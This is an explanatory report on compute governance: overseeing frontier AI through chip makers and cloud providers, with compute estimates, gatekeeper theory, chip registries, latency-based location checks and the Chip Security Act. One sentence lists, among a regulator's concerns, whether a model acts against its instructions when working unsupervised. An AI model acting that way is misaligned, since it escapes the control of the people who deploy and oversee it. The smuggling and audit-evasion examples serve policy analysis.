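# Monitoring AI Chip Makers and Cloud Providers Instead of AI Developers

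## How frontier AI models are built and who supplies the computing power

Supplier monitoring means overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) through the companies that provide its computing power. A regulator watches chip designers, chip factories and the operators of large data centers instead of, or alongside, the organizations that build AI models. The idea relies on two facts about frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Building one takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, and few companies can supply it.

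### Training, fine-tuning and inference

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long list of numbers (its parameters) together with a program that uses them to continue a text. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. A training program has the model predict each next word or word fragment (a token) in a passage from a vast collection of text, measures how far off the predictions were, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

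The resulting model can continue a text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen material. This material may be sample conversations or tasks for the model to attempt. In the method called reinforcement learning, another program scores the model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Light fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of the first training run, and an outsider who has downloaded a model can often do it on a handful of chips. The reinforcement learning that frontier developers do costs much more.

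Inference is the running of the finished model. The parameters now stay fixed, and the model produces its answer one token at a time.

Engineers count all of this work in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six FLOP per parameter per token and inference at about two. Take an invented model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

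- Training: 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- One answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10¹² × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

The training run uses as much computing power as answering 60 billion questions. A service with a billion users answers that many once each user has asked 60.

The usual reference chip for converting FLOP into a number of chips is Nvidia's H100. It is rated at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, the figure used in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI and its inputs. At that speed, the 1,000-token answer would take one H100 about a second. The largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, that of xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the same chip 8,000 years. A hundred thousand H100s would need 29 days at their rated speed, or about three months at a third of that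 speed, which is closer to what real runs achieve. Developers publish little about their newer models, so larger runs have probably taken place since.

A developer could in principle use fewer chips and train for longer. Training runs lengthened for years, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to this. But chips and methods improve during a long run, so if the run is long enough, a competitor who starts later on better hardware will finish first. Beyond that length, a developer who wants a bigger run has to add chips.

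The chips also have to work together. During training, the cluster must store each parameter and its working data, which together commonly take around 16 bytes per parameter. For the invented model that comes to 16 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes 200 chips. Developers therefore split each copy of the model across many chips, give each copy a different slice of the text, and have all the copies combine their adjustments before the next step begins. The chips exchange data constantly, and a slow connection leaves thousands of expensive processors idle, so developers have traditionally trained in one building or on one campus, over very fast links.

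A finished model needs far less memory than one in training. Stored at one byte per parameter, the same trillion parameters take up one terabyte, which fits on 13 H100s or on a single server of newer chips with more memory. Each such installation can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a popular product needs thousands of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. Only part of the research and training compute went into finished models. In 2024, by Epoch AI's earlier estimate, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

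### The supply chain

Many companies are involved in turning raw silicon into a chatbot. Equipment makers, such as the Dutch firm ASML, build the machines that print circuits onto silicon wafers. Fabs, mainly those of Taiwan's TSMC, use these machines to make processors. Memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor in the same package. Chip designers, of which Nvidia is the largest, design the circuits, order the chips from fabs, and sell or use them. Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro mount the chips in racks with cabling, power supplies and cooling. Data center operators house and power the racks, and either use them or rent them out. Model developers train the models. Deployers put the finished models to use. For example, a bank might build a customer-service assistant on a model it pays to access.

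The AI supply chain is most concentrated near its start. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), Heim, Anderljung and Belfield point out that a small number of firms, and at some steps only one, dominate chip design, chipmaking equipment and fabrication. The data centers that provide compute are less concentrated, though still highly so. Deployers, at the end of the chain, are very numerous.

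Some companies fill several roles in the supply chain. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, runs the data centers that hold them, trains its Gemini models there and builds those models into its products. OpenAI is moving in the same direction. It is in talks to install about 300 megawatts of chips it designed in a data center it would lease from the energy company SB Energy, The Information reported in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy Data Center*. Rules for chip designers and rules for developers may therefore both apply to the same firm.

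There is also a delay between the sale of a chip and its use. Designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that this customer can be a server assembler with no plan to run the chips. The chips must then be assembled into servers and installed, and installation takes weeks or months. Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. By this measure, the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Even with exact sales figures, a regulator would therefore be unsure whether millions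 of H100-equivalents were in operation.

### Owning compute and using it

AI developers often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta own most of the chips their AI laboratories use. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates, with 90% confidence ranges, for the five American developers with the most compute at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | Main owners of the chips |
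|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Its parent company |

Outsiders can currently estimate some companies' computing power better than others'. OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted those figures into chip counts using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling at the time. It then checked the result against OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025, which gave a similar figure of 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The Anthropic estimate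 has weaker support because it relies mainly on a memo to OpenAI's investors in which OpenAI, a direct competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity. Google and Meta do not disclose how much of their compute goes to their frontier laboratories, so the ranges for those two are wide.

Even for companies that own their chips, the number they own is a poor guide to how much computing power they use for frontier AI. Google held about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), roughly three times what DeepMind seems to have used. About half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, and some of the rest is used to choose advertisements and recommend videos. Meta also uses large numbers of AI chips to run its feeds, and since late 2025 it has signed deals to rent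 additional capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers in the table together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute, so a building full of AI chips may have nothing to do with frontier models.

Rental arrangements can have several layers. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds, newer and smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft then rents this capacity to its own customers. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through its own AI laboratory, but between May and October 2026 it agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), an article on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic has also written software that distributes its work among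 four families of chips at several cloud companies, so each company sees only part of that work.

The same prospectus describes a plan, "Anthropic Direct", that separates the roles further. The company leases chips itself and places them in dedicated facilities that partners run on its behalf, the first of which opened in 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). In one of the deals, which Epoch AI has traced, the formal owner of the chips is AI XPV Platform, a company that exists to borrow money from investors, buy racks of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Because the owner is a financing vehicle, a regulator who wanted to learn anything about AI development would also have to ask who operates the building and who decides what the chips compute.

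It is sometimes unclear which company counts as the user of a chip. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, on chips that Anthropic pays for but may not be free to redirect to research. Under its older arrangement with OpenAI, Microsoft paid for the chips and shared the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting in these cases, and says this choice could change its estimates by 10 to 25%.

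### What a regulator may want to know

The most basic information about frontier AI development is which organization is building a model, who controls that organization and which country it answers to. Next is scale, meaning how many chips the organization can use and how many FLOP went into training a given model. Scale matters because more training compute has generally produced more capable models, so an unusually large training run is an early sign of a system that nobody has tested yet.

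Other questions concern the model and the conduct of its developer. A regulator will want to know whether the model will help a stranger make a weapon, or act against its instructions when it works unsupervised. The regulator will also want to know how well the developer protects the model, because the trillion parameters in the earlier example fit on a few ordinary disks, and a thief who copied them could run the model without paying for the training. Finally, the regulator will want to know what has gone wrong, including failures that the developer caught before they did any harm.

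Heim and colleagues use "visibility" to mean a government's ability to understand who develops, uses and deploys compute-intensive AI, and how. They observe that data center operators already have some of this information from running their business, such as how many chips a customer uses, what type and when, and how much internet traffic passes through the cluster. According to Forlini, Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its cloud suppliers may learn about its operations and compute needs and use that knowledge to compete with it. Operators' records are directly relevant to who is building AI and at what scale, but they contain much less about how a model behaves, how it is protected or how it fails.

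Governments already regulate AI chip suppliers through export controls, which require a seller to get a license before sending certain goods or technology abroad or passing them to certain buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls for AI chips. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, places duties on chip exporters, foreign fabs and overseas data centers.

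## The argument for watching a few suppliers instead of many developers

Export controls put duties on suppliers because a government has little power over a buyer abroad. The argument for using suppliers more widely, to oversee AI development at home as well, runs as follows:

1. More and more organizations can build frontier models.
2. Each organization that a regulator oversees directly takes up staff and scarce expertise.
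3. All of these organizations need a great deal of compute.
4. Compute comes from a small number of companies.
5. Therefore the regulator should watch those companies instead.

The argument also needs an unstated fifth premise, that a regulator watching suppliers can learn and do enough of what it would by watching developers. This premise is the hardest to establish, but the four stated ones need checking too.

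### Counting models and developers

Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The first was GPT-4, released in March 2023. By mid-2025, the date of the newest entries, the list had 33 models, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from the model's test scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so it is uncertain which models near the threshold belong on the list.

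Twelve organizations built the 33 models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them, and the other nine built one or two each. The number of models has therefore grown much faster than the number of developers, and a regulator would have had to inspect twelve organizations to cover the whole list.

The best-known forecast, Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), also counts models. In April 2025, there were about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (median 81), where the ranges are 90% confidence intervals. They projected that the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year and assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They then divided that training compute among large and small models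 in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

In their forecast, Kumar and Manning assumed, rather than predicted, that more developers would train at the largest scales, pointing to newcomers such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral. Their figures partly reflect this assumption, so they are not independent evidence that the number of developers is growing.

Much of the projected growth also comes from keeping the threshold fixed while training runs get bigger. When Kumar and Manning counted only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any growth. A regulator interested only in the frontier could raise its threshold each year and keep a fairly steady workload. The workload would grow quickly for a regulator that kept watching every model above 10²⁵ FLOP, on the view that such a model stays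 just as dangerous when better ones appear.

The forecast for the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold looks reasonable so far. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced roughly two models a month above that threshold during 2024. If that pace held steady from mid-2025, the total would reach about 117 by the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's range but near the bottom.

The higher mark is harder to check. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. With a few weeks left, Epoch AI's public estimates place only three models clearly above that threshold: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. Developers may have trained many more without disclosing the compute. They may also have used their compute for other work. Transformer's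 *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the large companies put much of their compute into experiments and more efficient methods, and that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals. Nobody can tell these explanations apart using public sources. The companies that supplied the chips could get closer to an answer, which is one reason to ask them.

Jurisdiction limits direct oversight more than the number of developers does. Kumar and Manning warn that a government that underestimates how many models its rules cover may fail to build the capacity to enforce them, but a well-funded agency might be able to oversee a dozen developers, or even three dozen. Five of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list are based outside the United States: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. American inspectors cannot enter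 their offices, but an American agency can question the companies that sell them chips or rent them data centers. Huawei is a partial exception because it designs AI chips of its own. Supplier records might also reveal developers unknown to regulators, which direct oversight has no good way of finding.

### What makes compute easier to watch

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by 19 researchers, five of them at OpenAI. They argue that compute is useful to a regulator because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply is concentrated.

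Compute is detectable because the clusters used for frontier training are large and draw a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and they cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. A regulator can therefore list the sites to ask about, but can't list the models, because a satellite photograph of a data center doesn't show what its chips are computing.

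Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms once they have been published. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption method, which the American government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. A regulator can order a supplier to cut off a developer's access to compute, a sanction that works quickly.

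Because compute can be measured, a regulator can write a number into a rule and check what developers declare against it. At their rated speed, 10,000 H100s can perform at most about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. If a regulator knew that a developer had only those chips, it could be confident that the developer had not completed a 10²⁶ FLOP run in that time. No similar calculation exists for talent, because counting a laboratory's researchers or their citations gives a poor idea of what they can build.

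When supply is concentrated, a regulator has fewer companies to deal with, and a developer who dislikes the rules has few other suppliers to turn to. Sastry and colleagues note that only ASML makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, whereas each of the dual-use goods covered by the main nuclear export-control group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Further down the supply chain, the five largest owners of AI data centers, known as hyperscalers, hold about 71% of AI compute.

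Sastry and colleagues rate the other ingredients of AI on the same properties, along with the finished model:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

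These ratings are judgments, but most are hard to dispute. The last cell weakens the case for replacing developer oversight, because if the supply of trained models is also highly concentrated, the organizations that build them are few enough to watch directly.

Sastry and colleagues also cautiously compare chips to uranium. Inspectors track nuclear material from the mine to the reactor, and regulators might similarly track chips from the fab to the data center. The comparison fails once a model exists, because a thief can run a stolen model as it is but would still need uranium to use a stolen bomb design.

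Not every dangerous model needs frontier-scale compute. AlphaFold 2, a specialized system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A biological model built to do harm could take just as little compute, and a regulator watching only large purchases of compute would probably miss it. The claim that all developers need a great deal of compute is most likely to hold for general-purpose models at the frontier.

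### Kraakman's conditions for enlisting a third party

Governments enlisted private companies to police other people's conduct long before AI. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave the practice its standard theory. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant who declines to sign off on a client's fraudulent accounts. He proposed four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to internet companies:

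- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
- The gatekeepers have too little incentive of their own to prevent it.
- They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- The law can induce them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Compute suppliers meet some of these conditions better than others. Penalties are a weak deterrent when the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate, and Sastry and colleagues would reserve compute controls for such risks. Penalties are also weak against a developer who is abroad, short of money or unknown, but they should work better on a large American company with a reputation and assets to lose. Kraakman's theory therefore makes a stronger case for enlisting suppliers against obscure or foreign developers than against the well-known ones that build most frontier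 models.

Suppliers lack a commercial reason to turn customers away. Sastry and colleagues warn that cloud companies have a profit incentive to grant too much access. Tuch's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) describes the same weakness in banks, law firms and accountants, which depend financially on the clients they are supposed to monitor. This incentive makes a legal duty necessary, but it also gives suppliers a reason to do as little as the duty allows.

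Reliable prevention is the most doubtful condition. If one cloud company refuses a developer, the developer can try another or buy chips. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly do not need an outside cloud company. By Epoch AI's central estimates, those three accounted for about half of the compute used by the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. For that half, the gatekeeper and the developer are the same business. A regulator could still question Nvidia about the chips it sells to Meta, but Google designs its own chips.

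Reporting a very large customer should cost a cloud company little, since it already keeps usage records. Finding out what the customer is building costs more and is more intrusive. Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent third parties, and in AI most customers are innocent. Carlos Cortés of Palermo University in Argentina adds that the costs of gatekeeping fall most heavily on newcomers, which here would mean smaller cloud companies trying to compete with the hyperscalers.

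Zittrain explains that Kraakman also distinguished three jobs for a gatekeeper. A whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities. A bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail a simple test. A chaperone knows the client well enough to monitor and influence what it does over time. A cloud company could plausibly report an unusually large training run or turn away a customer on a sanctions list. To act as a chaperone, it would have to understand the customer's model and judge whether the customer had tested it properly, and owning the data center gives it no special ability to do that.

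### How losses compound

For supplier monitoring to replace developer oversight, three things have to go well in succession. The activity that matters must take place on monitored suppliers' chips. Someone must then recognize it for what it is. Finally, the regulator must be able to act on what it has learned, which takes legal power over the developer or the supplier and enough time to use it. The share of relevant activity that supplier monitoring deals with is the product of three smaller shares:

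share on monitored suppliers × share of that recognized × share of those recognized cases that the regulator can act on

The second and third shares are conditional. Recognition, for example, is measured only among activity on monitored suppliers. If a test correctly identifies 95% of training runs in cooperating data centers, that figure does not cover runs elsewhere.

In an example with invented numbers, developers carry out 100 training runs that a regulator would want to know about, and monitored suppliers host 80 of them. The suppliers or the regulator recognize 70% of those 80, or 56 runs. The regulator can do something useful about 75% of those 56, or 42 runs. The regulator therefore has no effect on 58 of the 100 runs, even though none of the three percentages looks very low.

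If every supplier in the world joined the scheme and the other two links stayed the same, the number of runs dealt with would rise only from 42 to between 52 and 53 out of 100. To deal with 90, three equally reliable links would each have to work about 96.5% of the time.

Even these figures may overstate how well the scheme would work, because they count every run equally. A developer with something to hide has a reason to avoid monitored suppliers, and to disguise its work if it can't avoid them. The runs that monitoring misses would then include a disproportionate share of the dangerous ones. For the same reason, cooperative companies' share of the world's compute is only a rough guide to their share of the risk.

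### Private power and the single point of failure

Relying on a few suppliers also gives those companies more influence over their customers and makes the regulator depend on their honesty and security. Laidlaw's *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (2010) discusses a similar problem online, where private companies take on tasks normally reserved for public bodies without being bound by the norms of public service. Sastry and colleagues add that records of who uses compute would attract thieves, that attackers could exploit tools for shutting chips down remotely, and that powerful companies might try to use the state's new authority for their own ends. The problem is worse in AI because Google and SpaceX would be reporting on Anthropic, which is both their customer and their competitor.

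Sastry and colleagues answer that regulators should decide who loses access, and cloud companies should only carry out their orders. They would also exclude small-scale computing from the rules and subject regulators to judicial review and internal inspectors. They estimate that AI chips for data centers made up less than 1% of advanced chips produced in 2022, so the rules need not affect ordinary computing. A defender of supplier monitoring can add that control over access is already concentrated. A hyperscaler can drop a customer today without explaining itself to any public body, and a well-drafted law might reduce its freedom to do so.

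This is a fairly good answer to the worry about private power, especially if suppliers only have to report. It does less to address the single point of failure. If one of five hyperscalers submits false or careless records, a regulator with no other source may never notice. The obvious safeguard is to compare its records with chip designers' sales and developers' own reports, but that requires some oversight of developers. More competition among suppliers would also ease the problem, and Sastry and colleagues note that competition authorities have been looking for ways to encourage it. But if they succeed, the original argument will lose one of its premises, that compute comes from only a few companies.

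### Replacement or supplement

None of the works discussed here argues that monitoring suppliers should fully replace monitoring developers. Sastry and colleagues write that governing compute "is not the whole story of AI governance", and they expect any system of frontier regulation to include rules on how companies deploy their models. Heim and colleagues call compute governance "one tool among many". *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, treats compute providers as intermediaries in a wider system, with roles in security, record keeping, verification and enforcement. Kraakman wrote that liability for third parties usually supplements efforts to deter wrongdoers directly. Tuch is more skeptical and argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only where, together with direct liability, it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives,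 and that this is very hard to show.

Replacement still deserves attention because a regulator could adopt it without meaning to. An agency that received regular reports from five hyperscalers but had no budget to inspect developers would in practice be monitoring suppliers instead of developers, whatever its founding law required.

The same invented numbers show why most advocates want both. Suppose direct oversight of developers would deal with 60 of the 100 training runs. If the two approaches failed independently, together they would miss only 40% of the 58 runs that supplier monitoring misses, or about 23. In practice their failures would overlap more, since a developer who hides from inspectors is also likely to avoid monitored suppliers. The number of missed runs would then be between 23 and 40, depending on how often the same developers escape both.

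## Tracking chips from the designer and the factory to the data center

Supplier monitoring can only work on chips the regulator knows about. A tracking regime would follow each AI chip from the factory to the data center where it runs. Counting the chips is fairly easy at the start because only a handful of companies are involved, but the chips end up with many owners in many countries.

### Few makers at each stage

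| Stage | Leading companies | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML | 100% |
| Fabs for the most advanced processors | TSMC | 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly 100% between them |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | More than 60% of all AI compute |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's chip sales data for the start of 2026, in which Google and Amazon account for much of the remainder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that most of the leading companies are in the United States or allied countries. It also cites an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023 were high-end AI chips for data centers.

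Monitors can learn different things at each stage of the supply chain. ASML's sales of lithography machines show who can make advanced chips but not how many they make, because each machine runs for years. Designers know who first buys their chips. The best places to count chips are the fab and the packager, the company that joins the finished processor to its memory.

### Counting chips at the factory

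A fab makes processors on silicon wafers 300 millimeters across, and each wafer holds about 60 processors the size of an H100. If a fab reports 20,000 wafers for one designer, those wafers can hold at most 1.2 million processors. If the packager reports 900,000 finished chips, the other 300,000 were defective or went somewhere else. Memory provides another check because each H100 carries five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The 900,000 chips need 4.5 million stacks, and a packager that hid another 100,000 chips would have to explain where it got 500,000 more stacks.

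The factory count also covers chips that never reach the open market. Google puts most of its TPUs in its own data centers, so a regulator can't tell how many exist from sales to outside customers. It could, however, compare Google's figure with TSMC's production records. Chips from Chinese fabs would not appear in the count.

American rules already require fabs and packagers to check who their customers are. A company barred from buying AI chips could try to have its own made by ordering them through a designer that looks harmless. Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, a fab must presume that any advanced processor from a designer BIS has not approved or authorized is a restricted data center chip. Unless the fab can rebut that presumption, it needs a license wherever a restricted chip would need one. Under the rule as originally issued, a fab could rebut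 the presumption if the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

The BIS rule of November 2026 keeps the presumption and narrows the ways to rebut it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The routes it affects depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent company is headquartered. The parent's headquarters matters because a company can set up a design subsidiary in almost any country. The rule took effect on November 19, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

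These duties make the fab what Kraakman calls a bouncer. They should stop some forbidden customers from getting chips made, but they don't show where a legitimately made chip is a year later.

### A registry of chips and their owners

To track AI chips, a regulator would need a registry listing every chip's identity, owner and expected location. A printed serial number is weak identification because a smuggler can copy it onto another chip. A secret cryptographic key stored inside the chip is stronger because the chip can sign messages with it, and no other chip can produce the same signature unless somebody has extracted the key.

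Every sale would then require an update to the chip's registry entry. Say Nvidia sells a chip to a server maker in Taiwan, which sells the finished server to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it to a data center in Malaysia. If the parties file each of the three reports correctly 97% of the time, the registry will have a correct history for 91% of chips (0.97³), leaving about 87,000 out of a million without one. Requiring both buyer and seller to report would help, because an error or lie by one of them would show up as a mismatch.

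*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most thorough recent assessment of location checks. It recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Otherwise, each reseller could claim that responsibility for the chip had passed to the next owner.

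The United States has parts of such a system. Under the November rule, a shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand needs no license if the final recipient is a qualifying company with an American headquarters or parent. Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter must still report the shipment, so BIS has a record of some sales in these countries.

### Confirming where a chip is

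A registry contains only what companies have reported, so someone has to check that it is accurate. The simplest check is attestation, in which the owner signs a statement that the chips are where they should be. Attestation costs very little and lets the government prosecute the owner if the statement is false. But the threat of prosecution does little to deter a shell company that may have dissolved by the time anyone checks.

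Inspections are more reliable, and an inspector doesn't have to see every chip. If a tenth of the chips at a site are missing, an inspector who checks 50 serial numbers at random has a 99.5% chance of discovering that at least one chip is missing (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If only one chip in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to 39%, and the inspector would have to check about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. These figures assume that the owner cannot borrow chips from another site before the visit. Inspectors have to travel, however, and CSET expects inspections to scale worse than remote checks as the number of chips grows.

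The remote method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message, or ping:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it immediately.
3. The landmark checks the signature and records the total time.

No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

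Light travels about 300,000 km a second, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km from the landmark. Signals in ordinary optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer for enforcement because a smuggler might send part of the signal by radio, which is faster than fiber.

A roundabout cable route, slow equipment or a deliberate pause can make a chip look farther away than it is, but the owner cannot make it look closer without copying its key to another device. An owner whose chip is where they say it is therefore has a reason to make it answer quickly. Using several landmarks can narrow the area further.

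The usefulness of the result depends on geography. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so if a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 17 milliseconds, it cannot be in Shenzhen. Ruling out China is much harder for chips in Hanoi, which is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. A chip would have to reply to a landmark in Hanoi within one millisecond to show that it had not crossed the border, and delays from ordinary network equipment could use up much of that time.

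CSET compared several methods of checking chips' locations by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. It concluded that a central ping system backed by physical inspections would work best, and found this more robust than video inspections, inspections by mail or inventory software. The system's cost would be "feasible but non-trivial", and it would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But CSET also concluded that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

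It can be hard to tell why a chip has not responded to a check. Someone may have smuggled it, but it may also be broken, switched off or in a secure facility without an outside connection. In a hypothetical case with a million registered chips abroad, if 1% were unresponsive for innocent reasons at any time, that would be 10,000 chips, enough for a sizable cluster. A regulator would have to look for patterns, such as one buyer's whole order going offline at once, and then send an inspector.

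### Tools already in use

Some companies already track their chips. Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips and others across its data centers for security reasons. Nvidia introduced a free tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025, and announced on November 30, 2026, that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool estimates location from signal delay and from data that servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

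Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips. If they were all H100s, they would amount to about 0.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents the industry had sold by the end of 2025. The share would be higher if some were newer chips, which each count as more than one H100. The new requirement also leaves out hyperscalers and companies that buy chips for their own use. Nvidia supplies the tool meant to show whether its sales were proper, even though it profits from each sale. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and reporting servers.

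Sellers bear some of the burden of tracking. Richard Rudometkin, sales chief of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia, said in Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) that the company has customers there who passed background checks and now face another layer of compliance. He still expects his company to adopt Nvidia's tool if it helps those customers get approval. This suggests that companies can be willing to cooperate with a tracking requirement when it comes with something buyers want, such as a faster license.

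### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require tracking of exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised text's main provisions and compares them with the original. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text supports most of Rehman's criticisms of the bill. The table's last column shows the latest date for each duty if the bill became law in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines.

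| Duty of the Commerce Department | May 2025 text | March 2026 text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on exported AI chips | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Require reports when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
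| Require the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Under the committee's text, a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and the Commerce Department decides which kind to require. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The reporting duty also covers evidence of tampering. Another clause would allow but not require the department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, which would come close to creating a registry.

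Rehman objects that periodic audits may be announced, giving the owner time to move things before the inspectors arrive. This is a serious weakness because the sampling figures above depend on the owner having no time to prepare. The Commerce Department could fix it by requiring unannounced visits, which the text does not forbid.

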